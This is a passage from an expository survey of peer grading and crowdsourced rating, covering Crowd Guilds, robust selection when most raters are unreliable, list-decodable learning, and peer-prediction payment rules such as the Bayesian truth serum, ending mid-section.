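PeerRank calculates everyone's standing from a single batch of grades. An organiser who employs people for longer can let their standing build up over time. In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016) designed such a system for online workers and modelled it on medieval craft guilds. They wanted to replace the reputation scores on sites like Mechanical Turk, which tend to be so inflated that they are of little use for judging a worker.

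All workers start at Level 1. The system picks a random sample of each worker's tasks, by default about one in ten, and pays someone one level higher to review it. Neither person knows who the other is. Workers also don't know which tasks will be reviewed, so they can't save their effort for those. The reviewer rates the work as belonging one level below the worker's current level, at that level, or one or two levels above it. The average of ten reviews determines whether the worker changes level. The system can also sample the reviews for review, and workers at any level can judge them, which gives junior workers a check on unfair seniors.

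The researchers recruited 300 Mechanical Turk workers for a two-week experiment and randomly assigned them to a guild or a control group. Workers in the control group also reviewed one another's work, but the reviews did not affect anyone's level, and workers never saw the reviews of their own work. The researchers mixed in tasks with known answers to measure true quality.

In the guild, workers' average ratings from their peers had a correlation of 0.36 with their true accuracy, compared with 0.18 in the control group, which was too weak to rule out chance. Workers' approval rates on Mechanical Turk did not reliably predict accuracy. Guild members also rated more strictly, giving an average of 2.5 out of 4, compared with 3.0 in the control group. Whiting and colleagues think this explains the difference in correlation, because inflated ratings gave good and bad workers similar scores. They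 also think people rated more carefully when their ratings decided who would be promoted.

This is modest evidence. A correlation of 0.36 means that peer ratings accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. With fewer than 200 workers in each group, the gap between 0.36 and 0.18 could be due to chance. The ranks also had little time to form. At the end, 151 workers were still at Level 1, with 30 at Level 2, 13 at Level 3 and 2 at Level 4. Some members distrusted the system, and one complained that reviewers were harsh in order to prove that they deserved their own level.

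### When most raters are wrong

Agreement and rank both depend on most raters being right more often than not. Suppose that on hard items the majority is right only 40% of the time. An expert who is right on 90% of these items matches the majority 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). A typical rater who is right on 40% of them matches it 52% of the time, or more often if typical raters share a misconception. A filter that requires 50% agreement with the majority would drop the expert and keep the typical rater.

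How much this matters depends on the mix of items. Suppose the typical rater is right on 80% of easy items and the expert on 90%. The expert agrees with the majority about 9 points more often than the typical rater on easy items and 10 points less often on hard ones, so the expert has higher overall agreement unless hard items make up more than about 47% of the total. An agreement filter will therefore often keep the right people, but a majority vote among them can still be wrong on the hard items. Similarly, Kurvers and colleagues found that agreement identified people who were accurate overall, but not those who were right on the items most people got wrong.

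PeerRank has the same weakness. Suppose a class has six students who share a misconception and four who understand the material. Each group gives its own members a grade of 1 and the other group 0. The plain averages are 0.6 for the larger group and 0.4 for the smaller one. Each round then gives more weight to the larger group's ratings, until its members all have a grade of 1 and the four who understand the material have 0. PeerRank can do worse than a plain average here because it widens the gap between the groups from 0.2 to 1.

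Asking raters how confident they are does not reliably identify the experts. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who never spoke to each other and took the answer of whichever one was more confident. This worked well when most people were right, but when most people were wrong, it gave worse decisions than the better member of the pair would have made alone. People's confidence depended on how common their answer was, not on whether it was correct.

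*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a different second question. Raters give their own answer and predict how other people will answer. The organiser then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Kurvers and colleagues suggest this method for the items on which their own approach fails.

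Suppose a quiz asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is more famous, and 65% of people say yes. Suppose people also know that, on questions like this, roughly 90% say yes when the famous city is the capital and roughly 65% say yes when it isn't. Nobody is certain which case this is, so everyone predicts a share of yes answers somewhere between those two figures. If both cases are equally common, people who answer yes will predict about 80% and people who answer no will predict about 71%, for an average of 76%. The method picks "no", the correct answer, because it gets 35% of the votes when people expected 24%.

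If the famous city had been the capital, 90% would have answered "yes", the average prediction would have been 79%, and the method would have correctly chosen "yes". A majority vote gives "yes" in both cases.

The method works because people who are unsure shift their predictions towards what would happen if the other answer were true, and an answer always gets fewer votes when it is false than when it is true. It fails if the votes would look the same either way, as when a false proof fools a class just as often as a valid proof convinces it. Raters also need a realistic idea of what others will say, and students who have never noticed a common misconception may not have one.

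The method also needs more raters than peer grading usually provides. The gap in the example is 11 percentage points, but with five raters each vote accounts for 20. Asking for predictions makes each rating take longer, and raters need a reason to predict carefully. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, an earlier scheme, pays raters using the same comparison between votes and predictions.

The method selects answers rather than people, but an organiser could use it to filter raters by how often they agree with its answers instead of the majority's. If those answers were right on 80% of the hard items, the expert would match them 74% of the time and the typical rater 44%, so the filter would keep the expert.

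## Finding good work when most raters may be unreliable

Six students who share a misconception can take over PeerRank by accident, and raters who want to mislead can do so on purpose. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) asked what an organiser can still learn when such raters are the majority, in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*.

In the model, n raters judge m items. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, but the organiser doesn't know which ones. The rest may do anything, including coordinating their ratings with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater judges about k randomly assigned items, and the organiser personally judges about k₀. The organiser wants to find the best fraction β of the items, say the top tenth. The method succeeds if the average quality of the items it selects, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε below that of the true best fraction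 β.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that this is possible for any α above zero. If the ratio of items to raters stays the same, neither k nor k₀ has to grow with the size of the crowd.

### Why the organiser has to rate some items

Suppose 40 of 100 raters are honest and tend to give high ratings to items 1 to 10. Another 40 copy this pattern on different items, giving high ratings to items 51 to 60 with the same rate of errors and the same amount of disagreement. The other 20 answer at random. An organiser who has only the crowd's ratings can only guess which group of 40 is honest, however many ratings there are, because swapping the groups and renumbering the items would produce the same table. Dishonest raters can always imitate the honest group this way when the honest fraction α is below one half, because they outnumber it.

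A few trusted ratings are enough to choose between the groups. At most 1/α separate groups of αn raters can exist, so there are at most two if α is 0.4 and at most 20 if α is 0.05. The organiser can take each group's list of the best items and check how good those items are.

To measure the average quality of a list to within 0.1, the organiser needs on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 ratings of items on it. If each list contains a tenth of all items, the organiser has to rate about 1,000 randomly chosen items to get about 100 that are on a given list. The organiser can use the same ratings to test every group's list, so the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

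### Finding the groups

Finding the groups is harder than testing them, because most pairs of raters have no items in common. If each rater judges 20 items out of 100,000, only about one pair in 250 shares an item. The algorithm therefore has to use the whole table of ratings at once.

Let A be a matrix with a row for each rater and a column for each item. A_ij is rater i's rating of item j, or 0 if there isn't one. The program looks for a second matrix M of the same size, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and indicate which items belong on each rater's list of the best. It chooses M to make the sum of all the products A_ij × M_ij as large as possible, within two limits:

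- each row of M adds up to at most βm
- the nuclear norm of M is at most (2 / (αε)) × √(αβnm)

The nuclear norm measures how many different patterns a matrix contains and how large they are. The standard way to split any matrix into simple patterns is the singular value decomposition. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers, and its size is called a singular value. The number of patterns is the matrix's rank, and the sum of their sizes is its nuclear norm.

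If 50 raters all have the same 10 items on their lists, M contains one pattern, with a nuclear norm of √(50 × 10) = 22.4. If each of the 50 has 10 items that nobody else has, there are 50 patterns and the nuclear norm is 50 × √10 = 158. A limit on the nuclear norm therefore favours lists that many raters share, and the program uses the ratings of similar raters to fill in the items a rater never saw. Limiting the rank would be more direct, but much harder to compute.

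The nuclear-norm limit includes a factor of 1/α because the program can't yet distinguish the honest group from its shuffled copies, so M must be able to hold up to 1/α groups. The proof uses the remaining factor of 2/ε to restrict the influence of dishonest raters, but Steinhardt and colleagues were unsure whether it was necessary. That factor makes the limit very loose for small crowds. With 100 raters, 100 items, α = 0.5 and β = ε = 0.1, the limit is 894, but the row limit already keeps the nuclear norm to about 316 or less, so the nuclear-norm limit has no effect.

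### Blocking spammers with the row limit

The limit on each row stops raters from gaining influence by praising many items. The paper illustrates this with ten raters and twelve items. Four honest raters agree that two of the items are good. The other six work in three pairs, and each pair gives the top rating to six random items and the lowest to the rest.

Suppose the program had no row limit and tried to select all items rated above one half, so that each top rating it included added half a point to its total. The honest group would add 4 points and use 2.8 units of the nuclear norm, or 1.4 points per unit. Each pair of spammers would add 6 points and use 3.5 units, or 1.7 points per unit, so the program would include the spammers first. With the row limit, no rater's list can have more than two items. A pair of spammers then adds 2 points and uses 2 units, or 1 point per unit, so the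 program includes the honest group first, at 1.4 points per unit.

### Choosing the final items

The organiser rates a random sample of items after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to these ratings. The program then gives each rater's row a score:

score of rater i = sum over all j of M_ij × r_j

Here r_j is the organiser's rating of item j, or 0 if the organiser didn't rate it. The program averages the αn rows with the highest scores. Some of these rows may belong to dishonest raters, but this does little harm because a row scores well only if it lists items the organiser likes.

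The average gives each item a share between 0 and 1. To turn the shares into a definite selection, the program lays them end to end along a line, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and selects the items at that point and at every interval of 1 after it. Each item's chance of selection therefore equals its share. Suppose four items have shares of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A starting point of 0.3 selects the first item, which covers 0 to 0.9, and the second, which covers 0.9 to 1.5 and so includes 1.3. The program then checks the selection against a second set of the organiser's ratings and draws again if the selection looks noticeably worse than the average did.

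### What counts as reliable

The proof makes two assumptions about the reliable raters and none about the others. The first is that the reliable raters' errors are independent, which the Dawid-Skene model assumes of all raters.

The second is that reliable raters roughly agree with the organiser about which items are better. Let r*_j be the organiser's true rating of item j, and A*_ij the rating that rater i would give it on average. Raters are "monotonic" if, whenever the organiser rates item j at least as highly as item h,

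r*_j - r*_h ≤ L × (A*_ij - A*_ih) + ε₀

If the organiser thinks one item is much better than another, each reliable rater must also tend to rate it higher. Harsh raters can meet this condition, since only the differences between ratings count. L is larger when the raters' judgements are weaker. If items are either good or bad and raters are right 60% of the time, their average rating is 0.6 for good items and 0.4 for bad ones, so L is 1 / (0.6 − 0.4) = 5. For the raters in the running example, who are right 80% of the time, L is about 1.7.

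This condition defines reliability as agreement with the organiser. If the organiser believes a false proof, the selected work will fit that belief, and the students who spotted the mistake will count as unreliable. The condition also covers every pair of items, so a student who marks everything fairly except one rival's essay can fail it.

### How many ratings the proof requires

Leaving out constant factors, the method needs

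k = (1 / (βα³ε⁴)) × (m / n) ratings from each rater

k₀ = log(1 / (αβε)) / (βε²) ratings from the organiser

With as many items as raters, α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 800,000 ratings per rater. The second gives 1,000 ratings by the organiser, or about 5,000 with the logarithm included. These workloads are impractical for a course or a labelling project, and most projects have fewer than 800,000 items to rate.

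The number of ratings needed also depends heavily on the assumptions. An ε of 0.2 would reduce the raters' work to 50,000 ratings each, while an α of 0.25 would raise it to 6.4 million. Weak raters also increase the number needed, because the full guarantee allows a shortfall of (L + 1) × ε + ε₀, and L is higher for them. Raters who are right 60% of the time have an L of 5, compared with 1 for raters whose average ratings equal the organiser's. Getting the same guarantee from the weaker raters requires an ε a third as large, which means 81 times as many ratings from each rater and 9 times as many from the organiser.

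The effort required doesn't depend on the size of the crowd. The same 1,000 or so trusted ratings would be enough for ten million items or ten billion. The organiser's share of the work is also close to the minimum possible. When α is no larger than β, any method needs at least about 1 / (βε²) trusted ratings.

Raters could probably do far fewer ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues thought it "tempting to hope" that log(1/α) / (min(α, β) × ε²) would be enough, which is about 700 ratings in the example instead of 800,000, but they didn't prove it. They also didn't test the algorithm on real or simulated ratings.

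### From ratings to other kinds of data

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), by the same three researchers, extends the idea from ratings to any data set in which only a fraction α of the points is genuine. In list-decodable learning, a program returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be nearly right. In semi-verified learning, it also gets a few trusted data points and returns a single answer. The two are closely related, since about log(s) trusted points are enough to choose from a list of s answers.

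They reason that fake data either resembles the genuine data and can't shift the answer much, or looks so different that the program can separate it out. For example, they showed how to estimate an average in many dimensions with a list of about 1/α candidates, where α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. If at least 51% of the data is genuine, one candidate is enough.

These early methods needed more data than the problem itself requires. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, studied how to find a group in a network from its members' links when everyone else's links are arbitrary. The earlier efficient method needed roughly 1/α³ links per person, and they showed that roughly 1/α² contain enough information to find the group. For α = 0.1, that is 100 links instead of 1,000, before constants and logarithms. However, their procedure takes far too long to run on large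 data sets.

### Fewer ratings from many more people

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, asked how small the reliable fraction can be if each person judges only a few items but the number of people is almost unlimited. Each item has a yes-or-no answer, each rater judges r random items, and reliable raters make a mistake with probability p. They proved that the organiser can recover nearly all the answers if

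α > 1 / (2 - 2p)^r

Suppose each rater judges two items and 30% of raters are reliable and make no mistakes. There are four possible combinations of answers to any two items. At least 30% of the people who judged both will give the correct combination, whatever the others do. The organiser can therefore rule out any combination given by 25% or fewer, and there is always at least one. Doing this for every pair of items leaves only a limited number of substantially different answer sheets, and a fixed number of trusted answers is enough to choose between them.

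If α is exactly at the threshold, dishonest raters can make every combination equally common, and the ratings then contain no information. The threshold drops quickly as r increases, but the number of raters needed is roughly the number of items to the power r:

| Items per rater | Minimum α, no mistakes | Minimum α, 20% mistakes | Raters needed for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 39% | 10 thousand |
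| 3 | 12.5% | 24% | 1 million |
| 5 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 10²⁰ |

Only the first two rows describe crowds that anyone could assemble. Meister and Valiant also suggest using the method to study a particular group, such as the students in a large market survey that didn't record who was a student. The "reliable" raters are the students, and the trusted answers come from a few students hired to judge some of the products. The mathematics is the same because the method only identifies people who agree with the trusted answers.

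### Catching a dishonest majority with a few tests

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) reduced the work per item when the goal is to train a program to label items. The method needs only a constant number of trusted answers and a constant multiple of the crowd labels that would be needed if every label were right. This holds even if 80% of workers are dishonest.

Suppose 20% of workers are reliable and are right 99% of the time. At least 19.8% of all workers will then give the right answer to any yes-or-no question, so a wrong answer can't get more than 80.2% of the votes, and the organiser can accept any answer that does. If the vote is closer, the organiser looks up the trusted answer and can exclude the workers who got it wrong, including any who lied. They will be at least about a fifth of all workers, whichever answer was right.

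Each test also excludes some reliable workers who made a mistake, so the proof requires reliable workers to have an error rate below α/16. When α is 0.2, that limit is 1.25%, far below the 20% error rate of raters who are right 80% of the time.

### How close the methods are to the limit

Researchers have come closest to the theoretical limit in a network version of the problem. In a network of n people, a group of k are all linked to one another. Their links to outsiders are random, and an adversary chooses the links among the outsiders. The adversary can build copies of the group, so a program has to return a list of about n/k candidate groups. According to *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (2022), knowing one randomly chosen member of the true group is then enough to identify it.

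Charikar and colleagues' method worked for groups of about n^(2/3) × (log n)^(1/3) people. Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property*, found a much simpler method. It repeatedly picks a few people at random, combines their patterns of links, and keeps everyone whose own links match the combination much better than chance would predict. Guruswami and Wang (2025), in *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, proved that it works for groups of about √(n log n). In a network of a million people, this lowers the smallest group that a program can find from about 24,000 to about 3,700, ignoring constants. No method can guarantee a list that short for groups well below √n, which is 1,000 people here.

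High accuracy still requires a huge amount of computation. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a program can estimate an average to any precision, even when most of the data is fake, if it may return a longer list of candidates and the genuine data follows a bell curve in every direction. The length of the list doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows as e^(log²(1/α) / ε²). With α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁸³ candidates before constants, and they proved that no method can do much better. About 19,000 trusted data points would be enough to choose between the candidates, but no computer could go through the list.

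Other recent work makes different assumptions about what the organiser knows or can check. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) allows each data point to have its own probability of being corrupt, instead of dividing the data into trusted and untrusted points. This would suit an organiser who trusts some raters more than others but none completely. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) lets the program choose the most informative data points for an expert to check.

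## Paying raters on a single question

The scoring and filtering methods described so far mostly assume that raters make an effort and answer honestly. Payment rules are meant to give them a reason to do both, and the simplest rules need only one item and two raters who have looked at it.

### Paying for agreement

The most obvious rule, which theorists call output agreement, pays two raters when their reports match. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish presented in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). Two strangers saw the same picture online and typed words until both had typed the same one, which earned them points. They couldn't communicate, and the instructions told them only to think like each other. Since the picture was all they had in common, the easiest way to match was to type words about it. In four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million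 labels for 293,760 images.

Players tended to agree on very general words, such as "man". To get more specific labels, the game made each agreed word "taboo" the next time the picture came up, but this helped less than its designers hoped. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that played using only the taboo words, without the picture. When these were "car" and "suv", for example, it guessed "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". The program matched its human partner on 69% of all images and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. Robertson and his colleagues explain that a player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak", because the partner is more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green".

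The same thing happens in the running example, where 90% of items are good and raters are right 80% of the time. If a match with an honest colleague earns 1 point, a rater who saw "bad" expects 0.62 points from reporting "good" and 0.38 from reporting "bad". If every rater reasons this way, they all report "good" and the organiser learns nothing. With raters this accurate, honesty is an equilibrium only if between 20% and 80% of items are good. Output agreement therefore fails when one answer is rare, and organisers often care most about the rare answer.

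### What output agreement elicits

Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, proved that output agreement has an equilibrium in which raters give the best answer that their common knowledge supports. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two raters may each recognise an oak without knowing that the other does, but it is common knowledge that the picture shows a tree, so in this equilibrium they both answer "tree". Such answers are good enough for many labelling jobs, and a group of botanists might well agree on "oak".

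However, raters who start out honest may not end up at this equilibrium. An example from Waggoner and Chen can be retold with two people marking proofs. Suppose 40% of proofs are valid, 35% contain a subtle error and 25% contain a glaring one. An expert can tell whether a proof has an error but not whether a novice would notice it, and the novice notices only glaring errors.

A novice who sees no error in a proof will honestly say "valid", because 40 out of every 75 such proofs are valid. An expert who finds an error knows that the novice misses such errors 35 times out of 60, so the expert says "valid" to match. Since the expert now always says "valid", the novice should too, even after spotting a glaring error. Both then approve proofs that they both know are wrong. The answer based on common knowledge would have been "invalid", since 60% of the proofs contain an error.

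Numerical estimates are safer because, if raters lose pay in proportion to the squared distance between their estimates, the same chain of reasoning leads them to the average that common knowledge supports.

No payment rule can avoid this problem entirely. Waggoner and Chen proved that honesty can't be strictly the best strategy in every situation unless the payments depend on what the organiser knows about the raters' information. Their proof uses the case of one expert among colleagues who know nothing about the item. The colleagues report the same thing whatever the expert sees, so the expert's best report is always the same too. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, added that even complete knowledge of the raters' beliefs doesn't help if two signals lead a rater to expect the same reports from everyone else. Every rule that rewards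 honesty therefore depends on some assumption about what raters know.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues assumed that the organiser knows the prior and the raters' error rates. The rater still reports only "good" or "bad". The organiser uses that report to calculate how likely a second rater is to report "good", and treats this probability as the first rater's forecast. The organiser then pays the first rater by a proper scoring rule, using the second rater's actual report as the outcome.

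In the running example, a report of "good" becomes a forecast that the colleague will say "good" with probability 0.784, and a report of "bad" becomes a forecast of 0.615. Under the quadratic rule, the squared probabilities for a report of "bad" add up to 0.6154² + 0.3846² = 0.5266. The rater therefore earns 2 × 0.6154 - 0.5266 = 0.704 if the colleague says "good" and 2 × 0.3846 - 0.5266 = 0.243 if the colleague says "bad". The full set of payments is:

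| | Colleague reports "good" | Colleague reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "good" | 0.907 | -0.229 |
| Rater reports "bad" | 0.704 | 0.243 |

A rater who saw "bad" and says so expects to earn 0.615 × 0.704 + 0.385 × 0.243 = 0.527. Reporting "good" instead would earn 0.615 × 0.907 - 0.385 × 0.229 = 0.470. The lie would still match the colleague's report more often, but the rater would lose so much when the colleague says "bad" that lying earns less on average. A rater who saw "good" also earns more by telling the truth, 0.661 compared with 0.604 for lying.

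The general proof is short. Suppose the colleague is honest. Let p be the probability that the colleague reports "good", given what the rater saw, and let q be the forecast that the organiser derives from the rater's report. The rater's expected pay is

p × 2q + (1 - p) × 2(1 - q) - q² - (1 - q)²

which can be rearranged as

p² + (1 - p)² - 2(p - q)²

The rater's report affects only the last term. An honest report makes that term zero, because the organiser does the same calculation as the rater and so q equals p. If the two signals lead to different forecasts, a false report makes q differ from p and lowers the rater's pay, in the example by 2 × (0.784 - 0.615)² = 0.057. The same argument applies to the colleague, so neither gains by misreporting while the other is honest. Miller and colleagues proved this for any number of possible answers and any strictly proper scoring rule.

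### How much the organiser has to pay

The incentive in this example is weak, because seeing "bad" changes the forecast by only 17 percentage points. An honest rater earns 0.626 on average, and someone who reports "good" without looking earns 0.611. Miller and colleagues point out that the organiser can strengthen the incentive by multiplying all payments by the same number, and can also add a constant to them without making honesty less attractive.

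Suppose a rater values the effort of looking at an item at ten cents. Each point has to be worth about $6.80, and an honest rater earns $4.25 on average. A rater who says "good" when the colleague says "bad" would owe the organiser $1.55. If the organiser adds $1.55 to every payment so that nobody owes money, the average rises to about $5.80 for ten cents of effort. The method is much cheaper when the answer is harder to guess. If half the items were good, each point would need to be worth only 77 cents.

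The organiser can also make each point worth more money, so that a rater with an outside interest in lying would lose more than they gain. In the running example, if a restaurant owner's friend would gain a dollar's worth of goodwill by hiding a bad meal, each point has to be worth about $18.

When ratings arrive one at a time, the organiser can compare each rater with the next one and update the prior after every report. But the last rater has no successor, and so has no reason to be honest. The second-to-last rater then has no reason either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by keeping the last three reports secret until all three are in, then comparing them in a circle. With ten raters, the eighth is compared with the ninth, the ninth with the tenth, and the tenth with the eighth.

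### The equilibrium where everyone says "good"

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone always reporting "good". Each rater then earns 0.907, compared with an average of 0.626 when everyone is honest, and a rater who alone switches to "bad" earns only 0.704. Raters can therefore earn 45% more by all reporting "good" without looking at the items, which also saves them work. Everyone always reporting "bad" is an equilibrium too, but it pays only 0.243.

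Waggoner and Chen proved that every payment rule with a finite number of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium. If raters ignore the items, the payment table defines an ordinary game. John Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium, although the players may have to choose their moves at random. Raters have no reason to depart from this equilibrium after seeing an item, because their colleagues' reports don't depend on the items.

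An organiser can at least stop uninformative equilibria from paying more than honesty. With three or more raters, Miller and colleagues suggest subtracting another rater's score from each rater's pay, so that the payments add up to zero and the raters can't all earn more by colluding. But they can still collude to save effort, because their average pay is zero whether or not they work carefully. Rules that compare reports across several items can do better.

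### Raters who disagree with the organiser's prior

Miller and colleagues suggest that a review site could estimate the prior from its records, for example by counting how many past products received good ratings from 10% of users, how many from 20%, and so on. The raters must also agree with the estimate, which is harder to achieve.

Under the quadratic rule, raters do best by choosing the report whose forecast is closer to their own belief. The forecasts in the example are 0.784 and 0.615, so the dividing line is at 0.70. Suppose one rater thinks that 97% of items are good instead of 90%. After seeing "bad", this rater expects a colleague to say "good" with probability 0.73, so should report "good". A rater who thinks only half the items are good and sees "good" expects a colleague to say "good" with probability 0.68, so should report "bad".

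Raters earn more by being honest only if they think the share of good items is between about 55% and 95%. That range is fairly wide, but the organiser can't tell which raters fall outside it.

Other private knowledge about colleagues causes similar trouble. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a mixed panel who has some idea of how the computer scientists will see a proposal, and who may shift their report towards that view. The organiser could ask for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view, and could also let raters state their own priors before they see the item. But Faltings wrote in 2023 that nobody had used the method in practice, because the organiser has to know the raters' beliefs and all raters have to hold the same ones.

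The peer truth serum, which Faltings also describes, needs only the frequency of each answer. It pays raters for matching and divides the reward by the answer's frequency. In the running example, 74% of honest reports are "good" and 26% are "bad", so a match on "good" pays 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 and a match on "bad" pays 1 / 0.26 = 3.85. A rater who saw "bad" now expects 1.48 for reporting "bad" and 0.83 for reporting "good". But the uninformative equilibrium is even more tempting, because if everyone always says "bad", each rater earns 3.85, compared with an average of 1.17 for honesty.

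### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets the missing information from the raters. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The raters must still share a prior, but the organiser doesn't have to know it. A rater's score is the sum of two parts:

information score = log(actual share of the rater's answer / average predicted share of that answer)

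prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × log(predicted share / actual share)

The average in the first formula is a geometric mean, which multiplies n predictions together and takes the nth root. The information score rewards "surprisingly popular" answers. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Raters maximise it by stating the shares they really expect.

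Honest answers pay because what raters see affects what they predict. In the running example, people who saw "bad" expect 38% of the others to say "bad", and people who saw "good" expect 22%. A rater who saw "bad" therefore thinks the crowd as a whole will underestimate how common "bad" is.

In a large, honest crowd, 20% of raters say "bad" if the item is good, and the average prediction is 24%. If the item is bad, 80% say "bad" and the average prediction is only 34%. With natural logarithms, the information scores are:

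| Rater's answer | Item is good | Item is bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.07 | -1.17 |
| "Bad" | -0.19 | 0.85 |

A rater who saw "bad" still thinks the item is good with probability 0.69. They expect 0.69 × (-0.19) + 0.31 × 0.85 = 0.13 from truthfully answering "bad" and -0.31 from answering "good". A rater who saw "good" expects 0.04 from truthfully answering "good" and -0.17 from answering "bad".

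The raters' scores add up to zero, so the average score is zero when everyone is honest. If everyone instead says "good" and predicts that everyone will, each rater also scores zero. Colluding therefore pays no more on average than honesty, though it takes less work.

Prelec's proof requires a large crowd. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three raters in which a rater can expect a higher score by lying. Items are good with probability 0.7, and raters see "good" on 80% of good items and 10% of bad ones. A rater who saw "good" expects to score -0.45 by saying so and 0.30 by answering "bad".

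The problem is that the organiser sets aside two of the three answers when calculating the actual share, which leaves only one. The formula adds 1 to the count of each answer to avoid shares of zero, so a single "good" becomes a share of two thirds. But raters who saw "good" predict a share of 76%, so "good" looks less common than predicted even when everyone says it. The number of raters needed to avoid this depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. The score can also fall without limit as a rater's prediction approaches 0% or 100%.

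### A truth serum for three raters

Witkowski and Parkes designed a robust version that works with three or more raters when there are two possible answers. Raters give the same two reports as before. Suppose the organiser wants to pay Dana and uses Eli and Fay for comparison. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take Eli's prediction y, the share of raters he expects to say "good", and let δ be the smaller of y and 1 - y.
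2. Calculate a "shadow" forecast f for Dana. This is y + δ if she answered "good" and y - δ if she answered "bad".
3. Pay Dana 2f - f² if Fay answered "good" and 1 - f² if Fay answered "bad".

The last step applies the quadratic rule, rescaled so that payments lie between 0 and 1. Dana earns a second score for her own prediction by the same formula.

Suppose Dana saw "bad" in the running example. If Eli saw "good", he predicts 78%, and Dana's shadow forecast is 100% if she answers "good" and 57% if she answers "bad". If she knew his signal, she would expect Fay to say "good" with probability 74%, because his signal and hers cancel out. That is closer to 57% than to 100%, so answering "bad" pays better. If Eli saw "bad", he predicts 62%, and the shadow forecasts are 100% and 23%. If Dana knew his signal, she would expect 42%, which is closer to 23%. Answering "bad" is better in both cases,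 so she doesn't need to know what Eli saw. On average she earns 0.757 by telling the truth and 0.615 by lying.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Eli's prediction uses one signal. Adding Dana's signal would raise the prediction if the signal is "good" and lower it if the signal is "bad". The two shadow forecasts are equally far from Eli's prediction, so the one on the correct side is always closer to what Dana would believe if she knew both signals. The quadratic rule pays more for closer forecasts. The logarithmic rule doesn't always do so, so the method can't use it.

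Raters can still earn more by colluding. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, each earns the maximum of 2, while honest raters average about 1.59. When there are at least four raters, Witkowski and Parkes suggest leaving one out at random and giving that person whatever remains of a fixed budget. Honesty then pays at least as much as any other equilibrium.

### What each rule assumes

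The robust version also depends on a shared prior, because Eli's prediction has to lie between the two beliefs Dana might hold. Suppose Dana thinks that 90% of items are good but knows that Eli thinks only half are. Eli then predicts a 68% chance of a "good" rating after seeing "good" and 32% after seeing "bad". If Dana saw "bad", she would put the chance at 74% in the first case and 42% in the second. Both are above Eli's prediction, so the upward shadow forecast is closer to her belief each time and she expects to earn more by lying.

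Witkowski and Parkes also designed a rule that doesn't need a shared prior. Raters predict a colleague's answer before they look at the item and again afterwards, and the organiser infers what they saw from whether the prediction rose or fell. This could work for product testers, but not for an opinion poll, because people already have their opinions when the organiser reaches them.

| Rule | Organiser must know the prior | Raters must share a prior | Minimum number of raters | Possible answers | What raters report |
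|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement (elicits common knowledge only) | No | Yes | 2 | Any number | Answer |
| Miller and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes | 2, or 3 to balance the budget | Any number | Answer |
| Bayesian truth serum | No | Yes | Large crowd | Any number | Answer and prediction |
| Robust truth serum | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | Answer and prediction |
| Predictions before and after looking | No | No | 2 | 2 | Two predictions |

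The last four rules also assume that raters' errors are independent given the item's quality, and that raters want to maximise their average pay. Cautious raters may prefer a safer payment with a lower average. Miller and colleagues suggest paying them in lottery tickets, so that a higher score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize.

Zhang and Chen designed a rule that works for small groups and for questions with more than two possible answers, without the organiser knowing the prior. It requires a condition slightly stronger than stochastic relevance, and the raters must still share a prior.

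Raters also have to believe that honest ratings will earn them more, and few will check the mathematics. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 payment rules and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful, partly because most are too complicated to explain to participants.

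## Paying raters across many tasks

With only one item, an organiser can't tell whether two raters agree because they examined the item or because they always say "good". With several items, the organiser can, because honest raters' ratings match more often when they judge the same item than when they judge different ones, while the ratings of people who always give the same answer match equally often in both cases.

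### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this difference into a payment rule for questions with two possible answers. A rater earns 1 point for matching a colleague on an item they both judged. The organiser then compares the rater's report on a second item with the colleague's report on a third, and deducts 1 point if those match.

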